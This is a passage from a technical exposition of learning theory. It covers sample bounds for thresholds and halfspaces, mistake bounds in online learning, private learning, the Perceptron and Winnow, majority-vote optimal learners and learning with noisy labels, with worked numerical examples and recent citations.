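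This proof cannot always use an interval with probability exactly ε, as some textbooks do, including *Understanding Machine Learning*, because such an interval may not exist. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2019) points this out. For example, if D produces only 0 and 1, each half the time, and a = 0.5, then every interval starting at a has probability 0 or 0.5, and none has probability 0.25. The proof works if I is instead the shortest interval from a, including its upper end point, that has probability at least ε. A sample misses I with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If it does not miss I, the error region lies inside I without its upper end point, and that smaller interval has probability at most ε. Tassarotti and colleagues checked the whole argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and found these two properties of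 I the hardest part to formalise.

### Any cut-off that fits the data

Other consistent learners may put the cut-off anywhere in the undecided gap, which runs from the largest negative example to the smallest positive one. A cut-off in the gap can be too high or too low. The error regions of the low cut-offs all end at a, so they are nested too, and the sample now has to hit one interval on each side of a. The union bound over these two events gives a failure probability of at most 2e^(−εm), so every consistent learner succeeds with

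m ≥ (1/ε) ln(2/δ)

examples, or 106 in the standard case. The general VC bound gives 1,284. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, prove the same formula for lines through the origin of a plane, which include thresholds as a special case, and show that an extra logarithm appears for general halfspaces in two or more dimensions. The method also works for shapes with a few sides. In Mohri's example of a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the learner outputs the smallest rectangle around the positive examples, and the sample has to hit one strip along each of the four sides. This takes (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples, or 480.

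The argument that bounded elimination's average error, by setting aside one of m + 1 examples at random, also bounds the average size of the undecided gap. The remaining example can lie in the gap left by the other m only if it is the smallest positive or the largest negative example of all m + 1, which has probability at most 2/(m + 1). The expected probability of the gap is therefore at most

2/(m + 1),

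and every consistent cut-off has its errors inside the gap. Kontorovich and Larsen obtain the same bound on the expected error of the worst consistent rule by integrating the failure probability over ε. After 106 examples it is 1.9%. For the learner that uses the smallest positive example, only one example matters, so the bound is 1/(m + 1).

The VC dimension of thresholds is 1, because a threshold can label a single point either way, but for two points p < q, no threshold outputs yes on p and no on q. Thresholds can label 93 different points in only 94 ways, out of about 10^28 possible labelings.

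### When an adversary chooses the examples

Random examples make it unlikely that new examples will land in the undecided gap, but they do not close it completely. In online learning, which Nick Littlestone analysed in the 1980s, an adversary chooses the examples instead of drawing them from a distribution. In each round the adversary presents an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then reveals the correct label. The adversary can adapt to the learner's predictions, as long as some rule in the class fits all the labels revealed so far. A learner has a mistake bound of M if it never makes more than M mistakes, however long the game lasts.

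Against thresholds, the adversary always asks about the middle of the undecided gap and then declares the prediction wrong. Suppose the cut-off lies above 0 and is at most 1:

| Round | Input | Prediction | Correct label | Where the cut-off can still be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | yes | no | above 1/2, up to 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | no | yes | above 1/2, up to 3/4 |
| 3 | 5/8 | no | yes | above 1/2, up to 5/8 |
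| 4 | 9/16 | yes | no | above 9/16, up to 5/8 |

After k rounds the learner has made k mistakes, and the possible cut-offs still fill an interval of length 1/2^k, so there is no mistake bound. Guessing at random does not help, because if the adversary chooses each correct label by tossing a coin, every learner is wrong in half the rounds on average.

The adversary's strategy is a tree with an input at each branching point and one branch for each label. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom fits some rule in the class. It equals the smallest mistake bound that any deterministic learner can achieve. The dimension is infinite for thresholds on the real line. If there are finitely many cut-offs, the learner can predict the label that at least half of the remaining cut-offs give, so each mistake eliminates at least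 half of them. With 2^64 cut-offs, the best possible mistake bound is 64.

Conjunctions are much easier than thresholds in this game. Elimination starts with 2n literals. Its first mistake deletes n of them and each later mistake deletes at least one more, so it makes at most n + 1 mistakes. With 100 inputs, the adversary can force at most 101. With random examples, however, conjunctions need more data than thresholds.

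A threshold learner can do well or badly depending on how its inputs are chosen. Suppose the true cut-off is 0 and the learner uses the smallest positive example so far as its cut-off. If the inputs are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it makes a mistake in every round. If they are independent draws from any fixed distribution, the probability of a mistake in round t is at most 1/t. Over the first 1,000 rounds, it then makes at most about 7.5 mistakes on average, compared with 1,000 on the halving sequence.

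In an intermediate setting, the learner knows the whole list of n inputs in advance and the adversary controls only their order and labels. The learner can then group the cut-offs that label the list the same way. There are at most n + 1 groups, so it makes at most log₂(n + 1) mistakes. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) shows that the adversary can force log₂ n mistakes, rounded down, by asking about the midpoint first, then the quarter points, then the eighths. For 1,000 inputs, both bounds round down to 9.

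*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) studies a setting where, in each round, an adversary chooses a distribution from a permitted family and the input is drawn at random from it. Thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 are learnable in this setting exactly when, for every ε, finitely many points can divide the interval into pieces whose interiors each have probability at most ε under every permitted distribution. One of these dividing points is then a good enough cut-off, so the learner needs to compete with only finitely many rules. For example, if no permitted distribution has a density above 10, 200 equal pieces are enough for ε = 0.05. The condition fails if the adversary can put all the probability on any single point it chooses.

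### When the learner must protect privacy

In the blood-test example, the learner that uses the smallest positive example publishes one patient's exact reading. A randomised algorithm is differentially private if, whenever two datasets S and S′ differ in one person's example, every set E of possible outputs satisfies

Pr[output on S is in E] ≤ e^α · Pr[output on S′ is in E] + β,

where α is a small constant such as 0.1 and β is zero or tiny. Privacy is pure if β = 0 and approximate if β > 0.

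The difficult part of private threshold learning is the interior point problem, which is to find any number between the smallest and largest of a set of data points. Without privacy, one can output any data point. Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization*, explain why this problem is equivalent to learning thresholds privately when the output must be a threshold. Any number between the smallest and largest examples near the true cut-off is a good cut-off. Conversely, one can find an interior point of unlabelled data by labelling the upper half yes and the lower half no, then learning a threshold.

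Under pure privacy, the number of examples needed must grow with the size of the grid. Suppose there are N possible values and a dataset consists of m copies of one value v. The only interior point is v, so a useful algorithm must output v with probability at least, say, 1/2. We can turn any such dataset into any other by changing its m examples one at a time, and each change can alter a probability by a factor of at most e^α. On any one of these datasets, the algorithm must therefore output each of the N values with probability at least e^(−αm)/2. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so m ≥ ln(N/2)/α. For 64-bit numbers and α = 0.1, this means at least 437 examples.

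Approximate privacy greatly reduces the number of extra examples that privacy requires, but some are still needed. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, proved that every private learner of thresholds on N points needs at least on the order of log* N examples, even if its output need not be a threshold. Here log* N is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from N, to reach 1 or less. Starting from 65,536, the successive results are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* 65,536 = 4. For 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits, log* is only 5. But log* N grows without limit as N increases, and the real line contains grids of every size, so no finite number of examples is enough to learn thresholds on it privately.

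The proof uses Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees regular patterns in any large enough structure. For any learner, there is a set of grid points on which the probability of outputting yes at x depends approximately only on how many of the m examples lie at or below x. An accurate learner must output yes with probability at most 1/3 in some interval between examples, and at least 2/3 in a higher one. There are only m + 1 such intervals, so the probability must jump by at least order 1/m across some example. Moving that example moves the jump, so the output reveals something about the example's position. Privacy limits the number of positions that outputs can reveal in this way to about 2^(m²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The set from Ramsey's theorem has a size of roughly the logarithm of N taken about m times, which exceeds this limit unless m is at least of order log* N.

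Cohen and colleagues nearly matched this lower bound with a learner that needs on the order of log* N examples, up to smaller factors. Its algorithm solves the interior point problem by repeatedly shrinking it:

1. It places the N values at the ends of a binary tree and follows a path down from the top until only a few examples remain below it.
2. It replaces each example with the level at which that example branches off the path. There are only about log₂ N levels, so the new problem has far fewer possible values.
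3. It applies the same method to the levels and finds one between the shallowest and the deepest. The part of the tree below the path at that level contains some of the examples but not all, so either its leftmost or its rightmost value lies between the extremes of the data. Choosing between two candidates privately is easy.

After about log* N repetitions, the problem has constant size. Each repetition uses up some examples. An earlier analysis let the privacy loss accumulate over the repetitions and gave a total of order (log* N)^1.5 examples. Cohen and colleagues showed that the loss hardly accumulates, because each part of the data is used only once. The first algorithm to depend on log* N needed on the order of 8^(log* N) examples, a factor of 32,768 when log* N = 5.

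Thresholds are also the main obstacle to private learning in general. Alon and colleagues use a theorem from mathematical logic that a class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when it contains arbitrarily long sequences of thresholds, so no such class can be learned privately. Later researchers proved the converse, that every class of finite Littlestone dimension can be learned privately. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) shows that on the order of L log L examples are enough for any class of Littlestone dimension L. The classes that are learnable under approximate privacy are thus exactly those with a mistake bound against an adversary.

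This general bound is far too high for thresholds, which have Littlestone dimension log₂ N but need only about log* N examples. Yan (2025), in *An Õptimal Differentially Private Learner for Concept Classes with VC Dimension 1*, proved that every class of VC dimension 1 can be learned privately from a number of examples of order log* L, up to smaller factors. Several researchers conjectured that few examples are enough for private learning whenever the VC dimension is small. In November 2026, Stemmer and Tsfadia, in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*, disproved this with classes of VC dimension 2 that need on the order of L log L examples, as many as Moran and Yan's bound allows. In these classes the examples come from a hidden chain of about L nested sets. One example is enough to identify a set in the chain, but a private learner cannot rely on a set that appears in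 only a few examples.

### One adjustable number, three different outcomes

Thresholds, point functions and the sine class from the first section each contain infinitely many rules on the real line and have a single adjustable number, but they differ in how hard they are to learn. A point function outputs yes at exactly one value t and no everywhere else. A learner can output no until its first mistake, which identifies t, so its mistake bound is 1.

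| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Learnable from random examples | Learnable against an adversary, or privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point functions | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Thresholds | 1 | infinite | yes | no |
| Sine class | infinite | infinite | no | no |

These differences depend on how many ways the rules can label a set of points and, if the examples are not random or the learner must protect privacy, on how long an adversary can keep the correct label uncertain. The number of rules or parameters cannot explain them. The PAC guarantee of 5% error from 93 examples does not hold when someone deliberately picks inputs from the undecided gap.

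## Weighted thresholds over many inputs: the single artificial neuron

Suppose a lender gives applicants 3 points for a steady income and 2 for a guarantor, takes off 4 for unpaid debts, and approves anyone with at least 3 points. This rule is a linear threshold function, or halfspace. It has a weight w_i for each of its n inputs and a cut-off θ, and it outputs yes exactly when

w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn ≥ θ.

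With a single input and a positive weight, a halfspace is a threshold on a line. With two inputs, the points where the weighted sum equals θ form a straight line, and the rule outputs yes on one side of it. An artificial neuron computes the same weighted sum and then applies a fixed function. If that function is a step from no to yes, the neuron is a halfspace, so halfspaces are the smallest neural networks.

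Conjunctions are halfspaces too. In *Lecture 3*, Vempala (2023) adds up the literals, writing 1 − xi for not-xi, and sets the threshold to the number of literals. The rule "x1 and not-x3" becomes x1 + (1 − x3) ≥ 2. Lowering the threshold to 1 gives the disjunction "x1 or not-x3". If all n weights are 1, a threshold of k gives "at least k of n", and a threshold just above n/2 gives a majority vote.

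Weights can also give some inputs priority over others. The halfspace x1 + 2x2 + 4x3 + 8x4 ≥ 4.5 is the rule "((x1 or x2) and x3) or x4". *Perceptron, Winnow, and PAC Learning* (Servedio, 2002) shows that halfspaces with weights that double like this can represent every nested function, meaning any rule that adds its inputs one at a time with "and" or "or".

Some simple rules are not halfspaces. "Exactly one of x1 and x2" would need w1 ≥ θ, w2 ≥ θ, θ > 0 and w1 + w2 < θ. The first two conditions give w1 + w2 ≥ 2θ, which is more than θ because θ > 0, so no weights work.

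### How many examples a halfspace needs

The VC dimension of halfspaces over n inputs is n + 1. It is at least n + 1 because halfspaces can produce every labelling of the origin and the n unit vectors, which each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The threshold θ is −1/2 if the origin should get yes and 1/2 if it should get no, and the weight w_i is 1 if the i-th unit vector should get yes and −1 if it should get no. These n + 1 points are all Boolean, so the result holds for yes-or-no inputs as well as for real numbers.

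For any n + 2 points p_1, …, p_(n+2), there is a yes/no labelling that no halfspace produces. Some numbers a_1, …, a_(n+2), not all zero, satisfy Σ a_i = 0 and Σ a_i p_i = 0, because these are n + 1 homogeneous linear equations in n + 2 unknowns. Suppose a halfspace output yes on exactly the points with positive a_i. Then every product a_i(w·p_i − θ) would be at least zero, and the products with negative a_i would be strictly positive. At least one a_i is negative, so the products would have a positive sum. But their sum is w·(Σ a_i p_i) − θ Σ a_i = 0, so no halfspace gives this labelling.

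Halfspaces give only finitely many different rules on Boolean inputs, so the counting bound applies to them too. Vempala gives an upper bound of m^n on the number of ways halfspaces can label m points, since n points fix a boundary in n dimensions. Setting m to 2^n, the number of Boolean inputs, gives at most 2^(n²) different rules for n ≥ 2. The table compares the resulting sample sizes in the standard setting of 5% error and 99% confidence.

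| Number of examples (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01) | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough, by counting rules: (n² ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε | 1,479 | 138,722 |
| Enough, by the VC bound of Blumer and colleagues, d = n + 1 | 14,120 | 129,642 |
| Necessary for any learner: n/(32ε) | 7 | 63 |

The counting bound grows with n² and the VC bound with n, yet counting gives the smaller number for every n up to 93. The VC bound multiplies each unit of d by 8 log₂(13/ε), which is about 64 here, and n² takes a long time to overtake 64n. Its constants come from the proof and can change with it. Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, quotes another classical form of the bound, by which every consistent rule has error at most

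2(d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ))/m

with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for m gives about 5,300 examples for n = 10 and 45,800 for n = 100, roughly a third of the earlier figures. Which bound is smaller at a given n therefore says more about the two proofs than about halfspaces. The difference in growth is real, however. For conjunctions, the logarithm of the number of rules has the same order as the VC dimension. For halfspaces it has order n², and careful counting cannot help, because the true number of halfspaces is also exponential in n².

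### Linear programming

Each example puts a linear condition on the unknown weights and cut-off. A positive example x requires w·x − θ ≥ 0, and a negative example requires w·x − θ < 0. Multiplying all the weights and the cut-off by the same positive number does not change the rule, so the learner can replace the second condition with w·x − θ ≤ −1. Finding weights and a cut-off that satisfy all these inequalities is a linear programming problem. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves such problems in polynomial time, so halfspaces are efficiently learnable.

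Those algorithms are only weakly polynomial, so the number of arithmetic steps can grow with the number of digits in the data. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps depends only on the numbers of variables and inequalities. Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimisation, and Kalai (2026) also reports the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*. The practical difference is small for learning from Boolean inputs, since each is a single digit, but with real-valued measurements the learner no longer needs more arithmetic steps when the data are more precise.

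Linear programming also detects when no halfspace fits the sample, which suggests a way to test whether the true rule could be a halfspace. *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples* (2026) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, testing needs no fewer examples than learning.

### The Perceptron and its margin bound

The Perceptron, which dates from the 1950s, learns its weights and cut-off by adjusting them only when it misclassifies an example. All of them start at zero. If it wrongly outputs no on an example x, it adds x to the weights and lowers the cut-off by 1. If it wrongly outputs yes, it subtracts x from the weights and raises the cut-off by 1.

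How many mistakes it makes depends on the margin, the room that some correct rule leaves between its boundary and the examples. To simplify the notation, let v = (w, θ) and z = (x, −1), so that w·x − θ = v·z, and let y be 1 for yes and −1 for no. Both corrections then have the form v ← v + yz. Suppose that some fixed u satisfies y(u·z) ≥ ξ on every example, for some ξ > 0, and that no x is longer than R. After M mistakes:

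1. The product u·v is at least Mξ, because each correction adds y(u·z) to it.
2. The squared length of v is at most M(R² + 1). Each correction adds 2y(v·z) + |z|². The first term is never positive, because the algorithm has just answered wrongly, and |z|² is at most R² + 1.
3. The product u·v cannot exceed the length of u times the length of v, so Mξ ≤ |u|·√(M(R² + 1)).

Squaring and rearranging gives

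M ≤ (R² + 1)|u|²/ξ².

The bound does not depend on the number or order of the examples. An adversary can still force endless mistakes on a threshold on a line by choosing inputs ever closer to the cut-off, because this drives the margin ξ towards zero and the bound towards infinity.

To obtain a consistent rule from a training sample, the learner runs the Perceptron over the sample repeatedly until it completes a pass without a mistake. This can be slow. In Høgsgaard's example, m − 1 negative points in the plane lie near (0, 1) and one positive point lies at (1/√m, 1). The learner makes only two mistakes per pass and needs on the order of m passes, or m² steps in total.

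### Winnow, when few inputs matter

For a disjunction of k out of n inputs, u can have weight 1 on the relevant inputs and a cut-off of 1/2, which leaves a margin of 1/2. The Perceptron bound is then (n + 1)(4k + 1), which grows linearly with n even if k is 3. Nick Littlestone's Winnow algorithm updates the weights by multiplication instead of addition. All weights start at 1 and the cut-off stays at n. If Winnow wrongly outputs no, it looks at the inputs that equal 1 and multiplies their weights by 3/2. If it wrongly outputs yes, it divides those weights by 3/2.

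When the target is a disjunction, Winnow never lowers a relevant weight, because it lowers only the weights of inputs that equal 1 when the correct answer is no, and every relevant input is then 0. Each time Winnow wrongly answers no, it raises at least one relevant weight that is still below n. A relevant weight reaches n after at most ⌈log₁.₅ n⌉ increases, so Winnow wrongly answers no at most k⌈log₁.₅ n⌉ times.

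The total of all the weights limits the wrong yeses. It starts at n, each wrong no adds less than n/2, and each wrong yes removes at least n/3. Because the total stays positive, P wrong noes allow fewer than 3 + 1.5P wrong yeses. Altogether Winnow makes fewer than

3 + 2.5k⌈log₁.₅ n⌉

mistakes, which grows as k log n.

| Most mistakes on a disjunction of 3 inputs | n = 100 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
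| Elimination | 101 | 1,000,001 |
| Perceptron | 1,313 | 13,000,013 |
| Winnow | 92 | 265 |

Littlestone's general theorem, which Servedio quotes, covers other halfspaces with positive weights and a margin. For disjunctions it gives a bound of 8 + 14k ln n mistakes, or 588 for k = 3 and a million inputs. Conjunctions work equally well, since "x1 and x2" is the negation of "not-x1 or not-x2". But Winnow's advantage depends on what typical inputs look like. R² is the largest number of 1s in any example, so if no example contains more than 20, the Perceptron makes at most 273 mistakes on the same task, however large n is.

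A mistake bound M also gives a PAC guarantee. The learner runs the algorithm on random examples and stops once the current rule has labelled s of them correctly in a row. The algorithm uses at most M + 1 different rules, and a rule with error above ε labels s random examples correctly with probability at most e^(−εs). So s = (1/ε) ln((M + 1)/δ) is enough, and the learner uses at most (M + 1)s examples in total. For Winnow with three relevant inputs out of a million, this comes to about 54,000 examples. The counting bound for conjunctions over a million inputs gives 22 million, because it doesn't use the fact that only three inputs matter.

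### Where Perceptron and Winnow fail

The same conversion shows that both algorithms learn a halfspace efficiently if its weights are small whole numbers. Servedio studied halfspaces that require enormous weights. One is the nested function that alternates "or" and "and":

(…(((x1 or x2) and x3) or x4) … or x(n−1)) and xn.

Any positive weights that represent the function must grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers from the third input onwards. With 101 inputs, the last weight must be more than 10^20 times the third.

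Michael Schmitt had already proved that on some distributions the Perceptron does not learn nested functions efficiently. Servedio found that this failure depends on a distribution concentrated on awkward inputs. If all 2^n inputs are equally likely, the Perceptron learns nested functions in polynomial time. When a nested function is written with doubling weights, each input has a different whole-number weighted sum, so very few inputs lie close to the boundary, and most corrections make substantial progress.

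Some halfspaces are hard for the Perceptron even when all inputs are equally likely. Johan Håstad constructed a halfspace whose whole-number weights must reach about 2^(cn log n) for some constant c > 0. The Perceptron changes each weight by at most 1 per mistake, so it needs at least that many mistakes to represent this halfspace exactly. Servedio sets ε just below 1/2^n, so that even one wrong input is too many. The formal definition of efficient learning allows time polynomial in 1/ε, which here means polynomial in 2^n. The Perceptron needs more than that, so it does not meet the definition, but this proof does not cover an error of 5%.

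Winnow can reach large weights quickly, but Servedio proved that it also fails: for any positive starting weights, multiplier and cut-off, there is a halfspace with positive weights, a distribution and an ε for which Winnow does not reach error ε in polynomial time. The proof also gives explicit sequences of examples on which Winnow makes exponentially many mistakes. Linear programming avoids this difficulty because it can represent a weight of 10^20 directly as a 21-digit number.

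### Why a larger class can be easier to learn

Restricting the weights can make learning harder. If every weight must be 0 or 1, a rule outputs yes when at least k inputs from some chosen set equal 1. In 1988 Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved that proper learning of this class is NP-hard, so an efficient proper learner would give efficient randomised algorithms for thousands of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

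One of these problems is to colour the points of a network with red, green and blue so that linked points always differ. A training sample can encode it. The inputs are a, b and one input for each combination of point and colour. In the list below, each example consists of the inputs that equal 1:

- {a, b} is positive, while {a} and {b} are negative. The chosen set must therefore contain both a and b, and k must be 2.
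- For each point v, {a, v-red, v-green, v-blue} is positive. The input a contributes only 1, so the set must contain at least one colour for v.
- For each link between u and v, {u-red, v-red} is negative, and so are the green and blue versions. The set cannot give u and v the same colour.

A rule with 0/1 weights that fits all these examples gives a valid colouring, and no such rule exists if the network has no valid colouring. A proper learner would have to find such a rule if one exists, because when all the examples are equally likely and ε is smaller than the probability of each one, a rule with error at most ε must fit every example.

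With unrestricted weights, the same sample is easy to fit. A rule that gives a and b weight 2, gives every other input weight 1, and sets the cut-off to 4 fits the sample for every network, including those that cannot be coloured. The larger class therefore contains rules that fit the data without providing a colouring. Because the weights can vary continuously, linear programming finds a rule that fits without trying out combinations of inputs.

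Allowing any real weights, rather than only 0 and 1, increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. Rules with 0/1 weights include every conjunction without negations, and those conjunctions already shatter n points. The VC dimension of the restricted class is therefore n or n + 1, compared with n + 1 for all halfspaces.

### Some consistent halfspaces are worse than others

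The VC bound for consistent learners contains a logarithm that the lower bound lacks. For conjunctions the logarithm disappears, because counting gives the optimal order for every consistent learner. Halfspaces behave differently. Kontorovich and Larsen proved that for every n ≥ 2 and every m > n there are a distribution and a true halfspace for which, with at least some constant probability, a consistent halfspace has error of order

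n ln(m/n)/m.

This can happen in the plane when inputs are drawn uniformly from a circle and the true halfspace outputs no on all of them. A straight line can cut off any arc, so a halfspace that outputs yes on the widest gap between neighbouring examples still fits the sample. With 1,000 random examples, the average gap is 0.1% of the circle, but the widest averages about 0.75%, because the widest of m random gaps is about ln m times the average. When the neuron has more inputs, a halfspace can output yes on several gaps at once. On the curve of points (t, t², …, tⁿ), the weighted sum is a polynomial in t of degree n, which can be positive on n/2 separate gaps and negative elsewhere.

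Lines through the origin of the plane are the exception. Such a line always labels half of the circle yes, so it cannot cut off an arbitrary small arc. It can differ from the true line only by a rotation, and the inputs it mislabels form two opposite wedges that grow with the angle between the lines. For each direction of rotation, these regions are nested like the error regions of thresholds on a line, so the bound for consistent thresholds holds here too.

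A learner can avoid the logarithm by choosing the consistent halfspace whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, as the support vector machine does. At most n + 1 examples determine this boundary, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. The argument used to bound elimination's average error therefore applies here too. If the learner draws m + 1 examples, sets one aside at random and trains on the rest, it can mislabel the held-out example only if that example is one of those that determine the boundary for all m + 1. The expected error is therefore at most (n + 1)/(m + 1). For n = 100, this bound reaches 5% with 2,019 examples, only 20 more than the corresponding bound for conjunctions requires.

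A low average error can hide occasional large errors, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked in 1974 whether the support vector machine also achieves the optimal order with high probability. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* that it does, with on the order of (n + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. Their proof uses the same stability property, that removing examples that do not determine the boundary leaves it unchanged.

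For some other classes, no proper learner can avoid the logarithm. One example is the class of rules on N points that each output yes on exactly one point. If the true rule's yes point has probability zero and the other N − 1 points are equally likely, every example in the sample is labelled no, but a proper learner must still choose a rule that outputs yes on some point. It can be sure of avoiding an error of 1/(N − 1) only after seeing all N − 1 other points, which takes on the order of N ln N examples. An improper learner can output no everywhere, which has zero error here.

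Bousquet and colleagues explain the difference by how many labelled points are needed to show that no function in the class fits the data. If no halfspace fits a set of labelled points, then no halfspace fits some subset of at most n + 2 of them. In the class whose functions each label exactly one of N points yes, no function labels every point no, but for any N − 1 of the points, some function labels them all no. Under general conditions, a proper learner can achieve the optimal dependence on ε exactly when there is a finite k such that every labelled set the class can't fit contains a subset of at most k points that it also can't fit.

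### Removing the logarithm by voting

Rules that err in different places can correct one another. If three rules each output yes on a different point, their majority vote outputs no everywhere, which is the answer that a proper learner could not give. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, used voting to find the first learner that achieves the optimal order for every class,

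(d + ln(1/δ))/ε,

building on a near-optimal voting scheme by Hans Simon. Hanneke's learner trains a consistent rule on each of about m^0.79 carefully overlapping parts of the sample and lets them vote. For 10,000 examples this means about 1,480 rules.

Kasper Green Larsen proved in 2023 that bagging can replace the careful overlaps. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 as a practical heuristic, trains each rule on examples drawn at random with replacement from the sample. According to Høgsgaard, 18 ln(2m/δ) rules are enough, which is 262 for m = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01.

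Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, reduced the number of rules in the vote to three. Their learner splits the sample into three equal parts, uses the same method to find a rule consistent with each part, and takes the majority vote. For halfspaces, the result is a small network in which three neurons feed a fourth with weights 1 and cut-off 2. The learner's expected error has order d/m, whichever method finds the consistent rules.

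The vote can be wrong only where at least two of the three rules are wrong. Let p(x) be the probability that a rule trained on one part mislabels x. The parts are independent, so two given rules both mislabel x with probability p(x)². Let group i contain the inputs with p(x) between 2^(−i) and 2^(−i+1). The general bound for consistent learners, applied inside a group, limits the group's probability to the order of i·2^i·d/m. If the group were much larger, each part would contain so many examples from it that the rules would be wrong there with probability below 2^(−i). Multiplying this limit by p(x)², which is about 4^(−i), gives i·2^(−i)·d/m. These terms shrink fast enough that their sum over all groups is of order d/m. For a single rule the factor is p(x) instead of p(x)², so the terms do not shrink and the logarithm can reappear.

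Independence between the rules matters more here than how much data each is trained on. Simon proposed a vote among three rules, one trained on the first third of the sample, another on the first two thirds, and the last on the whole sample. Aden-Ali and colleagues constructed classes for which this vote has error of order (d/m) log log(m/d), even though two of the rules are trained on more than a third of the sample.

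With high probability instead of on average, Aden-Ali and colleagues also had an extra log log factor in their own bound, and they conjectured that a better proof would remove it. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) supplied that proof in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the vote is at most

10^7 · (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

For halfspaces with n = 100 in the standard setting, this guarantee requires 21 billion examples, whereas the classical bound for a single consistent rule requires 45,800. The new bound becomes smaller than the classical one only when m/d reaches about 2^5,000,000. The theorem establishes how the error shrinks as the sample grows, but it is not useful for choosing a sample size.

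Voting also takes computing time, because most of these learners fit each rule to a large share of the sample. Høgsgaard's learner achieves the optimal order while fitting each rule to only 550d examples, chosen by a boosting method that gives more weight to examples that earlier rules got wrong. In the example where the Perceptron needs on the order of m² steps, bagging does too, while Høgsgaard's learner needs on the order of m, apart from logarithmic factors.

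This effort is specific to the realizable setting, where some rule in the class is perfect. When no rule is perfect, any learner that outputs the rule with the fewest training errors needs only the optimal number of examples, up to a constant factor, according to earlier results reviewed in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*.

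## Conjunctions and thresholds when some labels are wrong

Suppose the true rule over four inputs is "x1 and not-x3", and the elimination algorithm has reached this rule after the positive examples 1100 and 1001. The next example, 0110, is negative but wrongly labelled positive. Both x1 and not-x3 are false in it, so the algorithm deletes them. No literals remain, so the output is now always yes, and no later example can bring a literal back. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, one wrong label has raised the error from 0 to 75%.

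With random label errors, more data makes the elimination algorithm more likely to delete a variable that belongs in the conjunction. If 1% of labels are wrong and such a variable, x1, is 0 in half the examples, about one example in 200 has x1 = 0 and the label yes. Any one of these examples deletes x1, so the probability that x1 survives 1,000 examples is about 0.7%. A positive example labelled no does no harm because elimination skips examples labelled no. A threshold learner that sets its cut-off at the smallest positive example has the same weakness, since one healthy patient with a low reading and a wrong diagnosis lowers the cut-off to that reading. For halfspaces, a single wrong label can leave the linear program with no solution.

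### Labels flipped at random

In 1988 Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed the mildest kind of error, random classification noise. Each label is flipped independently with the same probability η, which is below 1/2. (At η = 1/2 the labels carry no information.) A rule with error e disagrees with the observed label if the rule is right and the label flipped, or the rule is wrong and the label not flipped. The probability of this is

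(1 − e)η + e(1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η)e.

The true rule has e = 0, so it still disagrees with the labels least often, and a rule with error above ε disagrees more often by at least (1 − 2η)ε. A learner can therefore output the rule with the fewest disagreements. The uniform convergence argument from the first section applies with (1 − 2η)ε in place of ε, so for a finite class H

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ((1 − 2η)²ε²)

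examples are enough. For conjunctions over 100 inputs with 10% noise this is about 144,000 examples, compared with 2,290 when all labels are correct.

But Angluin and Laird also proved that finding the conjunction with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, even if the conjunction contains no negations, so an efficient learner has to use the noisy data in some other way.

### Learning from averages

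Michael Kearns introduced the statistical-query model in the 1990s as a general method in which the learner never sees individual examples. In the version in Daniely's *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), the learner chooses a tolerance τ and a function Q that takes an input and its label and returns 1 or −1. It then receives some number within τ of the average of Q(x, y) over the distribution. An efficient algorithm makes polynomially many queries, with 1/τ at most polynomial in n.

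Conjunctions are easy to learn this way. As before, let p(z) be the probability that an example is truly positive and the literal z is false in it. Every literal of the true rule has p(z) = 0. If a conjunction contains all the literals of the true rule, its error is at most the sum of p(z) over its literals. The learner estimates p(z) for each of the 2n literals to within ε/(4n) and keeps those whose estimate is at most ε/(4n). It keeps every literal of the true rule, and any other literal it keeps has p(z) ≤ ε/(2n), so the total error is at most ε.

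To estimate p(z) from noisy labels, let q(z) be the probability that z is false, whatever the label, and r(z) the probability that z is false and the observed label is yes. Then

r(z) = ηq(z) + (1 − 2η)p(z).

The learner can measure q(z) and r(z) and solve for p(z). In the four-input example, with all inputs equally likely and 10% noise, the literals separate clearly:

| Literals | False: q(z) | False and truly positive: p(z) | False and labelled yes: r(z) |
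|---|---|---|---|
| x1, not-x3 (the true rule) | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| x2, not-x2, x4, not-x4 | 50% | 12.5% | 15% |
| not-x1, x3 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

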